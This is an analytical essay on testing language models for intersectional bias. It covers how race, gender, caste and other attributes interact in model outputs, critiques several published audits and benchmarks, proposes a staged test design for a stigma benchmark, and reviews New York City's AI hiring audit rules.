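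The sample was too small to support that conclusion. The dataset has 31 levels of caste and six of class, so its 10,000 people are divided among 186 pairs, an average of 54 each. Gender identity and orientation make only 12 pairs, so there are about 833 queer transgender people. An average over 54 people has a standard error about four times as large as an average over 833.

Poor working-class Dalits, who belong to castes that others historically treated as untouchable, were numerous enough for the researchers to test. The main test flagged this group in two of the 13 models on the separate answers, and in none on the nine scores. But when the researchers changed caste and class within the same descriptions, they found an interaction clearly above the yardstick in 12 models, about as large as the one for queer transgender people. The models typically attributed more conscientiousness, and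 less extraversion and neuroticism, to a poor Dalit than the separate effects of the two labels would predict.

The second test was more sensitive for two reasons. It compared four versions of the same person, so the effects of everything else in the description cancelled out. It also measured the whole interaction, which is the difference between differences, whereas the main test measured how far one group departed from the additive prediction. In the two-by-two loan table, that departure was a quarter of the interaction.

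The sample was very large for a bias test, but it included too few poor Dalits to reveal the interaction between caste and poverty. A targeted test detected it, though only because someone had decided in advance that this pair was worth checking.

The audit measures the traits that models attribute to people, not the decisions that models make about them. A model could rate a loan applicant as slightly less anxious than expected and still approve the same loan. Race is also not one of the six attributes, so the 3.0% does not estimate how often race and gender interact in lending or hiring.

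### Do White men without degrees face an interaction?

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate fictitious applicants for a loan, a job interview and an apartment from 0 to 100. The applicants in each setting had the same finances or work record but differed in gender, race (Black or White), age, citizenship (Western or non-Western) and education. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times in each setting, which gave 17,280 ratings.

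White men without a degree had the lowest average rating in all three settings among the eight groups defined by race, gender and education. Black women with a degree had the highest, by 2.9 to 3.7 points. On average, the models rated women above men, Black applicants above White ones and people with degrees above those without. White men without a degree are in the lower-rated group on all three attributes, so these separate effects predict that they would be rated lowest, even without a disadvantage specific to the combination.

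Chupilkin reports no estimates of interactions, but his averages allow a rough check. Each separate effect is the difference between two levels, so the less favoured level is half the effect below the overall average. If the effects add, White men without degrees should therefore be half the sum of the three effects below that average:

| Setting | Overall average | Sum of the gender, race and education effects | Additive prediction | Actual average |
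|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 77.29 | 3.01 | 75.79 | 75.87 |
| Hiring | 94.68 | 3.64 | 92.86 | 92.71 |
| Rental housing | 88.51 | 3.56 | 86.73 | 86.62 |

The group is between 1.4 and 2.0 points below the overall average, and the predictions are all within 0.15 points of the actual averages, so the group's low position is almost entirely the sum of the separate effects of its attributes.

The gap between the lowest and highest groups also closely matches the sum of the effects, but this is weaker evidence because the gap would match even if race and gender interacted strongly. The two groups, White men without degrees and Black women with degrees, differ in all three attributes. If the levels are coded as +1 and −1, reversing all three codes leaves the product of any two unchanged, so two-way interactions raise or lower both groups equally and cancel out of the gap.

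The check in the table avoids this flaw but has others. Three two-way interactions could cancel out within the group's own average. Interactions could also cancel out across models if they run in opposite directions, and the models did differ. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants for credit lower than White ones. White men without degrees had the lowest average in 30 of the 54 combinations of model and setting, including two ties. Because Chupilkin tested every combination, one could check his data for a large interaction in any single model.

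Chupilkin argues that looking at the attributes jointly reveals this group's position more clearly than looking at race or gender alone. That is a good reason to include education in an audit, but finding the group did not require testing all 32 combinations. A resolution 5 design with 16 of them estimates the same separate effects and would probably have identified the same lowest group.

### Labels that change only when two words change

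*HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) finds many more apparent interactions because it applies a different rule. It tested 18 models, from small text classifiers such as BERT to GPT-3.5. It replaced words associated with race, gender or body type in film reviews and legal texts, and discarded replacements that changed the grammar. It then checked whether the model still gave the text the same label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review.

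Replacing two words changed the label in 14.61% of the texts, and Souani and colleagues count all of these cases as intersectional bias. In 16.62% of these cases, or about 2.4% of all the texts, neither replacement changed the label on its own. They call this bias "hidden".

The larger figure says little about interactions, because one of the two words could be responsible for the whole change. The hidden cases are more relevant, but they are not the only possible interactions. If a task has two labels, coded as 0 and 1, these patterns can occur:

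| Label changes with the first word | With the second word | With both | HInter's result | Size of the interaction in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Hidden bias | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Bias, but not hidden | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Bias, but not hidden | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No intersectional bias | 2 |

The last row has the largest possible interaction, but HInter does not count it. Each word alone changes the label, and the two together restore the original label, just as in the opening loan example, where Black women had the same approval rate as White men.

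Hidden cases can also come from effects that add together in the model's scores, as in the temperature-zero example, where only Black women fell below the 50% needed for a "yes". When Rahul and colleagues applied HInter's rule to their four-version descriptions, it flagged every contrast in every model, including the yardstick. Its flags barely agreed with the interactions they had calculated from the same descriptions. Agreement was 0.059 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

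Some of the replacements don't give two attributes to the same person. In one example, GPT-3.5 labelled a review negative until "people who make the world laugh" became "trans women who make the world laugh" and "British moviegoers" became "Pakistani moviegoers". The two phrases describe different people, neither of whom is identified as a Pakistani trans woman. In another example, "manly" replaces "cute" as a description of a film. These cases show that a model's labels can be fragile, but they are poor evidence of how a model treats people with particular combinations of attributes.

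### Adding a second attribute to an existing test

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, added other attributes to published fairness tests that each concern one attribute. For example, "a man and a woman" might become "an Asian man and an Asian woman", while the question and the correct answer stay the same. They tested ten models on the 479,066 new items.

In one task, the model decides whether a passage contains bias. The table shows how answers changed for five of the models when the researchers added "Black" to passages about gender:

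| Model | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of change aggravation. They call the second masking because a correct answer to the new version can hide an error on the original. The aggravation rate is a percentage of the items the model originally got right, while the masking rate is a percentage of those it got wrong. If a model originally gets 80% of items right, an aggravation rate of 10% lowers its accuracy by 8 points and a masking rate of 40% raises it by 8 points. Overall accuracy stays the same, although 16% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

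Random variation can produce both kinds of change. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering an item correctly each time it sees it. If it sees the same text twice, the second answer will be wrong in 20% of the cases where the first was right (the worsening rate) and right in 80% of the cases where the first was wrong (the masking rate). Readers therefore need the same rates for repeated prompts before they can tell how much the added attribute matters.

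The researchers did compare race with a non-demographic word in another task, where the model chooses the less biased of several options. They inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" in the same position and tested five models. "Black" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.102, and "White" raised it by 0.025. "Standing" lowered it by 0.008. The effect of "Black" came almost entirely from three models. In the other two, both from the Qwen family, scores with "Black" were about the same as with "standing" or slightly lower.

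This control makes it unlikely that inserting just any word would have had the same average effect in those three models. It doesn't show how high the worsening and masking rates in the table would be from noise alone, because those rates come from a different task.

The comparisons also do not establish an interaction. Each one compares a passage that mentions gender alone with the same passage mentioning both gender and race. Testing for an interaction requires two more versions, one with race alone and one with neither. Without them, the word "Black" might have the same effect on every passage. The results give some reason to suspect this, since adding "Black" to the gender passages raised the F1 score of nine of the ten models and left the tenth unchanged.

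Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of models often changed after they added attributes, and they suggest that fairness is "not simply compositional across attributes". But rankings can change even when the attributes' effects simply add together. If one model scores 80 and another 78, and the added attribute lowers the first score by 5 points but leaves the second unchanged, the models swap places without any interaction between attributes.

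### What existing benchmarks cover

Some benchmarks cannot separate the effects of two attributes because of how their designers chose the prompts. *Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design* (Powers, Baldini and colleagues) examines the race section of BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. Many of its prompts mention a gender, but the original analysis did not include gender as a factor. More than half of the nearly 2,000 prompts about African Americans have male subjects.

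If the prompts about one race have a different share of men from the prompts about another, an effect of gender could look like an effect of race. It could create false differences between conditions in the stigma benchmark in the same way. BBQ also compares Roma people with only a few other ethnic groups, so an apparent bias against Roma people could partly be a bias in favour of those groups.

In their 2025 paper on multi-factor analysis, Powers and colleagues applied a more systematic approach to *SocialStigmaQA* (2023), a benchmark of about 10,000 prompts. The benchmark places people with 93 kinds of stigma in simple social situations and words the questions in several styles. Powers and colleagues sorted the factors that vary into three types: features of the subject, the prompt, and the model and its settings. They checked which combinations the benchmark covers, then analysed how the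 factors jointly contribute to bias. They also developed measures of bias for every subgroup.

Checking coverage first is sensible because no statistical method can recover a missing combination. Including the prompt as a factor may matter just as much. In all 13 models in the Indian audit, the largest effect of the scene a person appeared in was larger than the largest effect of any identity label. A test that crosses every race and gender but uses only one wording is still a reduced design, so it can't show whether the effect of race depends on the wording.

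### Models that follow one attribute and ignore the other

The strongest evidence that interactions are not rare comes from a different use of language models, in which researchers ask them to answer surveys as if they were people with particular attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models' answers with those of real respondents to 15 rounds of a Pew survey of Americans.

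The opinions of real groups were roughly the sum of the effects of their attributes. But in 75% to 82% of the simulated groups defined by two attributes, one attribute alone explained the answers better than the sum of both. A third attribute changed almost nothing. The models tended to ignore race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real people's opinions.

If an attribute has an effect on its own, ignoring it when it is combined with another attribute is a form of interaction. Suppose being a woman raises support for a policy by 5 points and being Black raises it by 10. If these effects were additive, support among Black women would rise by 15 points. If the model's response depends only on gender when both attributes are given, support rises by 5 points, so the interaction is −10 points.

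These results are compatible with the 3.0% in the Indian audit, because the two studies count different things. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare which of two predictions fits better, however small the difference. Rahul and colleagues count only departures large enough to stand out among 738 pairs. Suppose each of two attributes shifts a model's answers by 0.2 standard deviations, and both together also shift them by 0.2 instead of 0.4. One attribute alone then predicts the combined shift exactly, while the sum is off by 0.2 standard deviations. The additive test rarely detects interactions that small.

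Imitating a person is also a different task from judging one, so a model whose answers don't vary with race when it imitates a survey respondent may still judge loan applications differently by race. But the result makes it risky to assume that additivity is normal in language models.

### Few interactions, but not in random places

One reading of this evidence is that large interactions are uncommon, so testing fewer combinations is usually safe. The Indian audit flagged a small share of pairs, and adding the separate effects predicts the rating of Chupilkin's lowest-rated group almost exactly. This is fairly reassuring for a study that measures an average over many kinds of people. If one of 12 equally common combinations scores 20 points below its additive prediction and the rest match theirs, the overall average is only 1.7 points lower than predicted.

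The second reading is that interactions are few but concentrated in the groups a reduced design is most likely to omit. The evidence for this is stronger than the low overall rate suggests, because the two largest interactions in the Indian audit involve queer transgender people and poor Dalits. Testers often leave out transgender people by using only two genders, and caste has so many levels that even a large sample may include few cases of each. A tester who dropped the rarer levels to save money would remove these groups first.

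A tester who chooses a few combinations at random and then uses the same ones for every case can still miss an interaction. If the tester picks four of the 12 combinations of gender identity and orientation, the chance of including queer transgender people is one in three. But measuring an interaction directly requires four combinations that form a two-by-two table, such as heterosexual men, queer men, heterosexual transgender people and queer transgender people. Only six of the 495 possible selections form such a table with queer transgender people in it, a chance of 1.2%.

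The evidence is mixed for race and gender, the attributes that testers most often cross. The applications in Chupilkin's test included an income, a credit score or a detailed work record, and the effects of race and gender on the group averages were nearly additive. But race and gender interacted strongly when Salinas and colleagues got bicycle offers from GPT-4 without giving it details. Both studies tested every combination of race and gender, but they differed in their models, tasks, cues and level of detail. So a low rate of interactions in one test is weak evidence that the effects of race and gender will be additive in another.

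## When a reduced set of combinations is valid

A researcher who tests only some combinations of race and gender, on the grounds that neither attribute matters, relies on four premises:

1. Changing the described person's race or gender changes the outcome by less than a margin that matters.
2. This holds for the model, task, cue and outcome in the present study, not just for those in an earlier one.
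3. Race and gender do not interact with each other or with the case.
4. The people in the test are balanced by race and gender, or the analysis allows for the imbalance.

If all four conditions hold, the reduced test gives nearly the same result as a full crossing. Most of them are unnecessary for estimating an average over people, but researchers who claim that a model treats groups alike have to prove most of them themselves.

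### How well the premises hold up

Evidence that race and gender have small effects nearly always concerns averages. Even if the average race and gender gaps are each under 5 points, White men and Black women could differ by almost 10 points if the effects add, and the averages set no useful limit on the difference if they don't. In the loan example where opposite gender gaps cancel out, both average gaps are zero, but a tester who described only White women would report an approval rate 5 points too low.

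A stronger premise would be that no two combinations differ by more than 5 points in any test case. A tester could then describe a person of any race and gender and ignore interactions and balance. But somebody would have to test every combination to establish this.

Null results often don't carry over to a new task or cue, and even a new cutoff can change the result. Gaebler and colleagues converted GPT-3.5's ratings of the real teaching applicants into pass or fail. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when the pass mark was 5 out of 5, but less often when it was 4. When it was 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates are imprecise, and the applicants differed in more than race, so this isn't a clean measure of bias. But a researcher who had looked only at the pass mark of 3 would have had no reason to expect the differences at 4 and 5.

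Testers can easily overlook interactions between demographic attributes and the case, because these depend on details that may not seem demographic. The four vignettes that Sankar and colleagues added to the stigma benchmark all mention an age, and three also mention a job. The bipolar disorder vignette describes a 34-year-old HR coordinator, and the benchmark combines it with every education level, including eighth grade. A model's response might mention how unusual that is. The older vignettes mention no job, so education could matter for some conditions and not for others. Gender could also matter in the eating disorder vignette, about a marketing associate who counts calories and follows wellness influencers, if the model associates that behaviour with women.

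Balance is the easiest premise to satisfy because the tester controls it and can check it before sending any prompts. It is also easy to neglect. For example, three independent draws per condition usually leave out at least one race.

### What each kind of result needs

| What the study estimates | Small effects | Evidence from the same setting | No interactions | Balanced or random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
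| Average stigma over the people described | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Stigma in answers compared with reasoning, for the same people | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only to generalize to other people |
| One condition compared with another | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed within each condition |
| Average gap between men and women | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, if the study states the mix of people | Needed |
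| Whether the model treats all groups alike | The study must show it | The study must supply it | The study must show it | Needed, but not enough |

The margin of error on an average should also reflect how few people were tested. Suppose a test collects 14 responses about each of three people with one condition, and the model's reasoning is stigmatizing in 6, 8 and 10 of the responses, respectively, an average of 57%. Treating all 42 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 72%, while treating the three people as a random sample gives 22% to 93%. (The second interval would be slightly narrower if it allowed for there being only 18 possible people.) Over all eight conditions, with similar variation in each, the second method's margin of error falls to about 6 percentage points either side. The design can therefore support a statement about overall stigma, but it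 gives only a very imprecise estimate of the rate for one condition.

A study can't show that a model treats groups alike by using a reduced design that assumes the effects are small, because that is the conclusion it needs to establish. The tester needs to estimate each gap between groups, collect enough data to show that it lies within the margin that counts as equal treatment, and check for groups or cases where it doesn't. A reduced design saves money by not collecting the data these steps require.

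### Can a reduced design reveal its own failure?

A common objection to reduced designs is that they are circular. The tester assumes that the effects of race and gender add, leaves out a combination for that reason, and then has no data that could contradict the assumption.

A tester who leaves out Black women can't tell whether the model in the loan example approves 55% of them, the rate an additive formula predicts, or 45%, because the other three rates are the same in both cases. An additive formula has three unknowns (a starting rate, a race effect and a gender effect), so it fits any three rates perfectly, and the fit is not evidence that the effects are additive.

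The objection is correct about designs that leave out a combination. It is weaker against designs that draw combinations at random for each case, since every combination eventually appears and the tester can compare them. For other reduced designs, the best reply is evidence from outside the reduced data, either from a pilot that tests every combination on a few cases or from a later check that tests some of the missing ones.

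If a pilot test crosses race and gender for schizophrenia and finds no interaction, applying that result to bipolar disorder still assumes that the two conditions are alike. But this is a smaller assumption than one based on a different model's answers to a different kind of question, and the tester can check it by crossing race and gender for another condition chosen at random.

### A staged design for the stigma benchmark

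A full crossing of the stigma benchmark takes 2,016 prompts for each model and set of instructions. A staged design could begin with 756:

- **Two conditions, fully crossed.** At 252 prompts each, this takes 504.
- **Six conditions with a balanced draw.** With three people and 42 prompts each, this takes 252.

With eight models and two sets of instructions, this is 12,096 responses instead of 32,256.

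The tester should cross race and gender with the conditions where they seem most likely to matter, such as eating disorders and schizophrenia. Models may associate eating disorders with women, and how strongly they associate schizophrenia with danger could vary with race or gender. Both conditions also received many stigma tags, so the results have room to vary. Finding no large effect in these conditions is more reassuring than finding none in two conditions where nobody expected one.

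The other six conditions have 18 places between them, exactly enough to use every combination of race, gender and education once:

| Condition | Eighth grade | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | White man | African American man | Hispanic woman |
| Alcohol dependence | White woman | African American woman | Hispanic man |
| Daily troubles | African American man | Hispanic man | White woman |
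| Borderline personality disorder | African American woman | Hispanic woman | White man |
| Bipolar disorder | Hispanic man | White man | African American woman |
| Psychosis | Hispanic woman | White woman | African American man |

Every condition includes each race and each education level once. The tester should shuffle which condition gets which row. Three people can't be split evenly between two genders, so a small gender imbalance remains. Using six people per condition would remove it and bring the total to 1,008 prompts, still half the full crossing.

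The analysis has to give each condition equal weight because two-thirds of the 756 responses come from the two crossed conditions. If the stigma rate is 60% in those two and 40% in the other six, the average over all responses is 53%, but the average over the eight conditions is 45%.

#### What the crossed conditions can detect

The crossed conditions provide 252 pairs of responses about a man and a woman who share a race, education level, condition and question. Suppose the judge flags only one response in 30% of pairs, with no overall gender gap. If the pairs are independent, which is optimistic, the standard error of the gap is 3.5 points. This is enough to show that the gap is under 10 points, but not under 5.

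The test is much less sensitive to interactions. There are 84 pairs for each race, so the difference between the gender gaps for White and African American people has a standard error of 8.5 points. The smallest interaction the tester could reliably detect in one model is about 24 points. Combining eight models could reduce this to about 8 points, but only if the models share the interaction. A pilot that finds no problems therefore rules out large failures but not moderate ones.

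#### When to cross everything

Before collecting any data, the tester should decide which results would lead to a full crossing of all eight conditions. Reasonable triggers are:

- a race or gender gap in either crossed condition that is clearly larger than the margin;
- a gender gap that clearly differs between races, or between the two crossed conditions;
- either of these in a third condition, which the tester picks at random from the other six and crosses afterwards.

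Crossing the third condition takes another 210 prompts. If two of the six conditions have a strong interaction, checking one condition at random has a one in three chance of picking one of them, and checking two different conditions has a 60% chance of picking at least one.

Remarks about race or gender, like the one about John's schooling, are also a warning sign that is easy to check for. If the benchmark's judge finds any in one of the six reduced conditions, the tester should test every combination of race and gender in that condition, even if the averages look normal.

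With ten separate checks at the 5% level, chance alone would trigger a full crossing about 40% of the time. The tester could correct for this, but a fairly lenient threshold makes sense because a false alarm adds 1,260 prompts, whereas a missed interaction can make the published conclusion wrong. Even with a full crossing, the total is no more than 2,016 prompts, because the first 756 responses are part of it. If the chance of a trigger is 30%, the expected total is 1,134. Both totals assume that the model stays the same between stages, which is not certain with a hosted service.

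### Collecting every response and scoring a sample

When scoring takes most of the time, a tester can collect all 2,016 responses and score only some of them. At two minutes per response, scoring 336 of them would take a clinician 11 hours instead of 67.

Those 336 responses should be spread over more than 24 vignettes. Suppose again that responses about one vignette have a correlation of 0.3. Scoring 14 responses for each of 24 vignettes gives about as much information as 69 independent responses. Scoring two or three for each of 144 vignettes, for the same total of 336, gives about as much as 240 independent responses. The real gain is smaller because vignettes for the same condition share most of their text, but it should still be considerable.

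A tester who wants to measure gaps should instead pick some questions in each condition and score the responses about all 18 people. Otherwise the scored responses about men and women may answer different questions. With either sampling method, the multiple-choice answers take almost no effort to score, so the tester can analyse those for everyone. If the tester also collects all the text responses, other researchers can score the remaining ones later.

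An automated judge makes scoring cheaper but can introduce bias. On 100 passages that experts had annotated, Claude Opus 4.5 found 91.6% of the correct stigma tags, and 95.1% of the tags it assigned were correct. These figures pool all groups. Suppose half of the responses for each gender are stigmatizing, but the judge detects 92% of them for men and 82% for women. The measured rates would be 46% and 41%, a gender gap that comes entirely from the judge. A check on 100 passages could easily miss this difference in detection. The tester could remove names, pronouns and race labels before scoring, but that would also hide stigmatizing remarks about race or gender.

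### Rules that require results for combinations

Some testers must report combinations by law. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group.

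The rule includes an example with invented applicants. These are some of its 14 combinations:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 197 of 385 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 75 of 164 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Asian men | 167 of 321 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 135 of 295 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
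| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Overall, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. But it favors men by 6 points among Asian applicants and women by 4 points among Black applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American guideline, an impact ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign. Every ratio for race alone or gender alone is at least 0.84, so the warning sign appears only in the table of combinations.

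However, the warning is based on 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate also makes small groups look worse by chance. If a fair tool selected half of all applicants and each of the 14 groups had only 12 people, it would select nine or more people from the top group about two-thirds of the time. A group with the expected six selected would then have a ratio of 0.67 or less.

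Under the rule, an auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still include the reason for the exclusion and the group's size and selection rate. A combination of race and gender is more likely to fall below this limit than a single race or gender group. In the example, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants are 4.6% of the total, but the women among them are only 1.2%.

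Auditors normally have to use records of real applicants, who also differ in qualifications, so an impact ratio doesn't isolate the effect of race or gender. If there are too few records, auditors can use test data, such as fictitious applications. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), requires auditors to explain the source of test data but sets no other requirements for it and no standard for statistical significance. According to the list, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A random draw of combinations could meet the reporting requirement if every combination appeared often enough, but a design that changes one attribute at a time could not, because it has no selection rates for some combinations.

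The annual audit requirement remains in force. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), a legal survey from August, describes it as a current obligation. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and listed no pending change to the audit rule.

Compliance with New York City's AI hiring law seems low. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) could find only 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. In December 2025, the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed the same sample of companies as the city agency and found many more possible violations. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement now that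 the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and a larger budget.

Judging by Cunningham and Witt's account, two newer state laws do not require bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees of its use. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and also relies on notices, but courts there may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. An employer who relied on a reduced test might then have to explain why the test left out the group the complaint is about.

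### What a paper should disclose

A paper that uses a reduced design should give readers enough information to judge which results depend on it:

- the target quantity, and how much weight each combination has in any average;
- a table of the people tested in each condition, because a seed alone doesn't reveal them;
- the reason for the reduction, whether cost or a belief that race and gender have no effect;
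- for any claim of no effect, the estimate, its confidence interval, the margin, and the model and outcome it comes from;
- error bars that treat the described people, not the individual responses, as the sample;
- any pilot or later check, with the triggers the researchers set in advance;
- the gaps and interactions that the design cannot estimate;
- if the researchers scored only a sample, how they chose it and whether they have released the rest.

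Sankar and colleagues already release their dataset and code, so a reader can recover some of this. A short statement in the paper itself would be more useful. For the staged design, with made-up results, it might read:

> To limit cost, we tested all 18 combinations of race, gender and education for schizophrenia and eating disorders, and only three people for each of the other six conditions. We weighted each condition equally in the averages. For schizophrenia and eating disorders, reasoning was stigmatizing 1 percentage point more often for women than for men (90% interval: −5 to 7). We could have missed interactions between race and gender of up to about 24 percentage points, and we do not estimate racial or gender gaps within the other six conditions.
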